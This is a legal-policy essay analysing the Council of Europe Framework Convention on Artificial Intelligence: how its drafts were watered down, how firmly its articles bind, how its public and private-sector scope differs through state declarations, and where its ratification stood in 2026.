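An earlier draft of the treaty was stronger, as the phrase "watered down" implies. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, traced the changes through the published drafts. The Zero Draft of June 2022 gave "AI subjects", its term for people whom an AI system affects, the right to see the relevant records, ask for a human to review a decision, and know when they were dealing with an AI system. The July 2023 draft dropped most of these rights. It kept the right to know, but the final treaty only requires states to "seek to ensure" that people receive notice, "as appropriate for the context".

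Fanucci therefore described the change correctly, but governments had never agreed to the stronger version. When the CAI published the revised Zero Draft in 2023, it noted that its chair and secretariat had prepared the document. General wording had also been an option since 2020, when CAHAI explained in its feasibility study that a "framework convention" would set out broad principles and leave states considerable discretion over how to apply them. CAHAI thought that more states would join such a treaty, and that detailed rules might be premature or obstruct innovation.

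Hernández Ramos (2025), who chaired the CAI, defends his own committee's choice of principles in *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention*. European lawyers take for granted that human rights can affect relations between private parties and that any restriction of a right must be proportionate. According to Hernández Ramos, these ideas had no place in the legal systems of some other negotiating countries, such as the United States and Japan. Individual rights need detailed rules, and the negotiators could agree only on general ones. He adds that existing human rights law was enough for the treaty's purpose, so no new rights were needed.

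This is a good answer to anyone who wanted a new human right for the age of AI, but a weaker one to objections about losing the rights in the Zero Draft, which were mostly practical procedures. With only a general right to privacy or equality, a rejected applicant does not know whether a person will review the decision.

### How firmly the articles bind

A principle can still impose a legal duty. The strength of that duty depends on the wording of each article, which varies a good deal in the text the Council of Europe (2024) adopted.

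| Article | What a state must do | What it may decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 12, reliability | Take measures to promote reliable AI systems | Which measures are "appropriate"; they "could include" quality and security requirements |
| 14, remedies | Have measures so that people can get enough information to contest a decision, and can complain to an authority | How to fit remedies into its own legal system; it owes them only where its existing international obligations require them |
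| 15(2), notice | "Seek to ensure" that people know they are interacting with AI | In which contexts notice is appropriate |
| 26, oversight | Set up or designate an independent body with the powers and resources it needs | Which body to choose, and which powers it needs |

Article 12 is hard to breach because almost any policy on AI quality would satisfy it. Article 15(2) only requires states to make an effort, so a state could comply even if many people never received notice. Article 26 is much firmer, and a state would plainly violate it by appointing no oversight body or a body that took orders from a minister. States also cannot opt out of articles they dislike, because the only reservation the Convention permits concerns the division of powers in federal states. Fanucci's phrase "fraught with caveats" fits some articles well but is too sweeping for the whole treaty.

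Her doubts about enforcement are better founded. States report periodically to a Conference of the Parties, starting within two years of joining. The Conference consists of the states' own representatives and can make recommendations. Parties that disagree about what the treaty means must settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means. The Convention creates no court and no international body to which individuals can complain. In practice, enforcement would depend on national courts and on the oversight bodies that governments choose.

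Stoyanova agrees that the negotiators lowered the level of concrete protection, but argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker. She compares the Convention with the AI Act, which applies its heaviest duties to a list of high-risk uses. A system on the list can escape them if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". Deciding whether a risk is significant raises difficult questions about causes and how much interference with a right is acceptable. The Convention has no high-risk category, so a developer cannot avoid its general obligations by arguing that a system falls outside one.

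This argument about how many systems the Convention covers is sound, but it does not show that the duties are demanding once they apply. Stoyanova herself finds that Article 4, the general duty to keep AI consistent with human rights, adds little detail to existing law. She hopes the treaty's principles will guide the development of human rights standards. That could matter a great deal in the long run, but it offers little certainty to someone challenging a decision now.

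### Public bodies and private companies

Article 3(1) treats the public and private sectors differently. Subparagraph (a) requires each state to apply the Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by "private actors acting on their behalf". Subparagraph (b) requires it to "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of all other private actors, in a way that fits the Convention's object and purpose.

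Each state must declare, when it signs or ratifies the treaty, how it will carry out subparagraph (b). It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's main principles and obligations, to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time, but it must still meet its existing human rights obligations whichever option it chooses.

A state that chooses the alternative to full application has to fulfil only subparagraph (b), the duty to address risks and impacts. The Council of Europe's online summary overstates this duty by describing the alternative as "other measures to comply with the treaty's provisions". According to the explanatory report, the state does not necessarily need new legislation and may use administrative or even voluntary measures. Stoyanova finds it hard to draw a clear line between the two choices, partly because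 full application also leaves states a lot of discretion.

The early drafts of the treaty covered AI activities whether a public or private actor carried them out, but the July 2023 draft dropped this wording.

### A hiring algorithm under each option

A ministry and a private firm might both use software that ranks job applicants and rejects those at the bottom. The explanatory report includes recruitment among the areas where one side has much more power than the other.

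The ministry falls under subparagraph (a), whatever the state has declared. The state must have measures to ensure that the ministry's use of the software respects the ban on discrimination, and to assess and document its risks. If the software could significantly affect human rights, a rejected applicant must also be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority. The ministry cannot avoid these duties by paying a recruitment company to run the software, because the company would be acting on the ministry's behalf.

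The rules for a private firm depend on its country's declaration. Norway has chosen to apply the Convention in full to private firms, so once the Convention binds Norway, it will have to provide for the same kinds of assessment, information and complaint when a Norwegian firm uses the software as when a ministry does. Norwegian law would still set the details, which could differ from those for ministries.

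Ukraine has chosen other measures. It would have to address the risks of private hiring software, but it could rely on existing discrimination law and a voluntary code of practice for employers. The Convention would not require it to ensure that rejected applicants could find out how the software ranked them. Ukraine could still pass a strict law of its own, and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply.

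The treaty therefore permits what can fairly be called a "double standard", though not every state will apply one. Fanucci's criticism is strongest on private firms, and it matters most to ordinary people there because firms make many of the decisions about jobs and credit.

### The Assembly's objection and the chair's defence

Others shared Fanucci's criticism. In the April 2024 opinion that proposed narrowing the security exemption, the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) unanimously welcomed the draft treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. The Assembly, whose rapporteur Ævarsdóttir drafted the opinion, called the different treatment of companies "a significant loophole". It argued that the clause made the treaty's obligations less predictable and conflicted with states' existing duty to protect people from human rights abuses by private actors.

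The Assembly was more forgiving of the treaty's general wording, which it accepted as a consequence of reconciling different legal traditions. It still thought that some principles, such as privacy and equality, could have been written as individual rights. It proposed adding a reference to human review, protection for whistleblowers, an article on health and the environment, and powers for oversight bodies to investigate and act on complaints. The final text contains none of these. The Assembly urged the Council of Europe's members to choose to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it, but did not propose amending the private-sector clause.

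Hernández Ramos's account helps to explain why the Assembly left the clause unchanged. He writes that the question of how to cover companies nearly derailed the negotiations. The CAI had to adopt the treaty by consensus, so it finally had to choose between a text that allowed different treatment and no treaty. Small groups worked on the problem during the last plenary, and delegates reached agreement only on the evening of the final day, 14 March 2024. Ævarsdóttir, who attended several plenaries for the Assembly, complained that some of the last compromises on scope had reached the full committee too late for meaningful debate. Fanucci, as CINGO's representative there, would have had the same difficulty.

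Hernández Ramos considers the result "very positive". The Convention does not stop any state from applying the same rules to the public and private sectors, and he thinks other laws, such as the AI Act, can regulate companies better. He also prefers the Convention to a patchwork of national laws, but this is his weakest argument, because the clause lets each state choose its own measures for companies and so preserves much of the patchwork. His stronger point is that a stricter treaty was not available. In her published comments, Fanucci does not address whether having no treaty would have been better than having this one.

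### Ratification and the first declarations

The Convention is still not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, but by 23 October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, only the EU had ratified. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, the Council of Europe (2026) announced. There appear to have been no more ratifications by early December.

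The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members, because the EU is not a member. Fifteen members have signed, including Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but none has ratified. Even if four more signatories, including three members, ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. Hernández Ramos had expected the first ratification to set off a wave of others, but there was no sign of one five months after the EU ratified.

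The delay weakens the case for the compromise, because the United States, Canada and Japan, which wanted flexibility over companies, have signed but not yet accepted a binding obligation in return. Nobody can test Fanucci's prediction about enforcement yet either, because the Conference of the Parties does not exist and no state has had to submit a report.

Three parties have declared how they will apply the treaty to companies. Norway and the EU chose to apply it in full, while Ukraine chose other measures. The other 18 signatories do not have to declare their choice until they ratify. So far, the clause has led to both the equal treatment its defenders said was possible and the unequal treatment Fanucci criticised.

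In its declaration, the EU says it will apply the treaty's chapters to companies "through the implementation of" the AI Act, with other EU laws contributing where relevant. The treaty should therefore create few new duties for companies in the EU. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) had proposed almost the same wording for the declaration a year earlier.

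The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so its high-risk rules are important for a firm that uses hiring software. The exemption that Stoyanova describes would probably not help the firm, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. But until the postponed high-risk duties begin in December 2027, a rejected applicant would have to rely mainly on older EU rules, such as those on data protection and discrimination.
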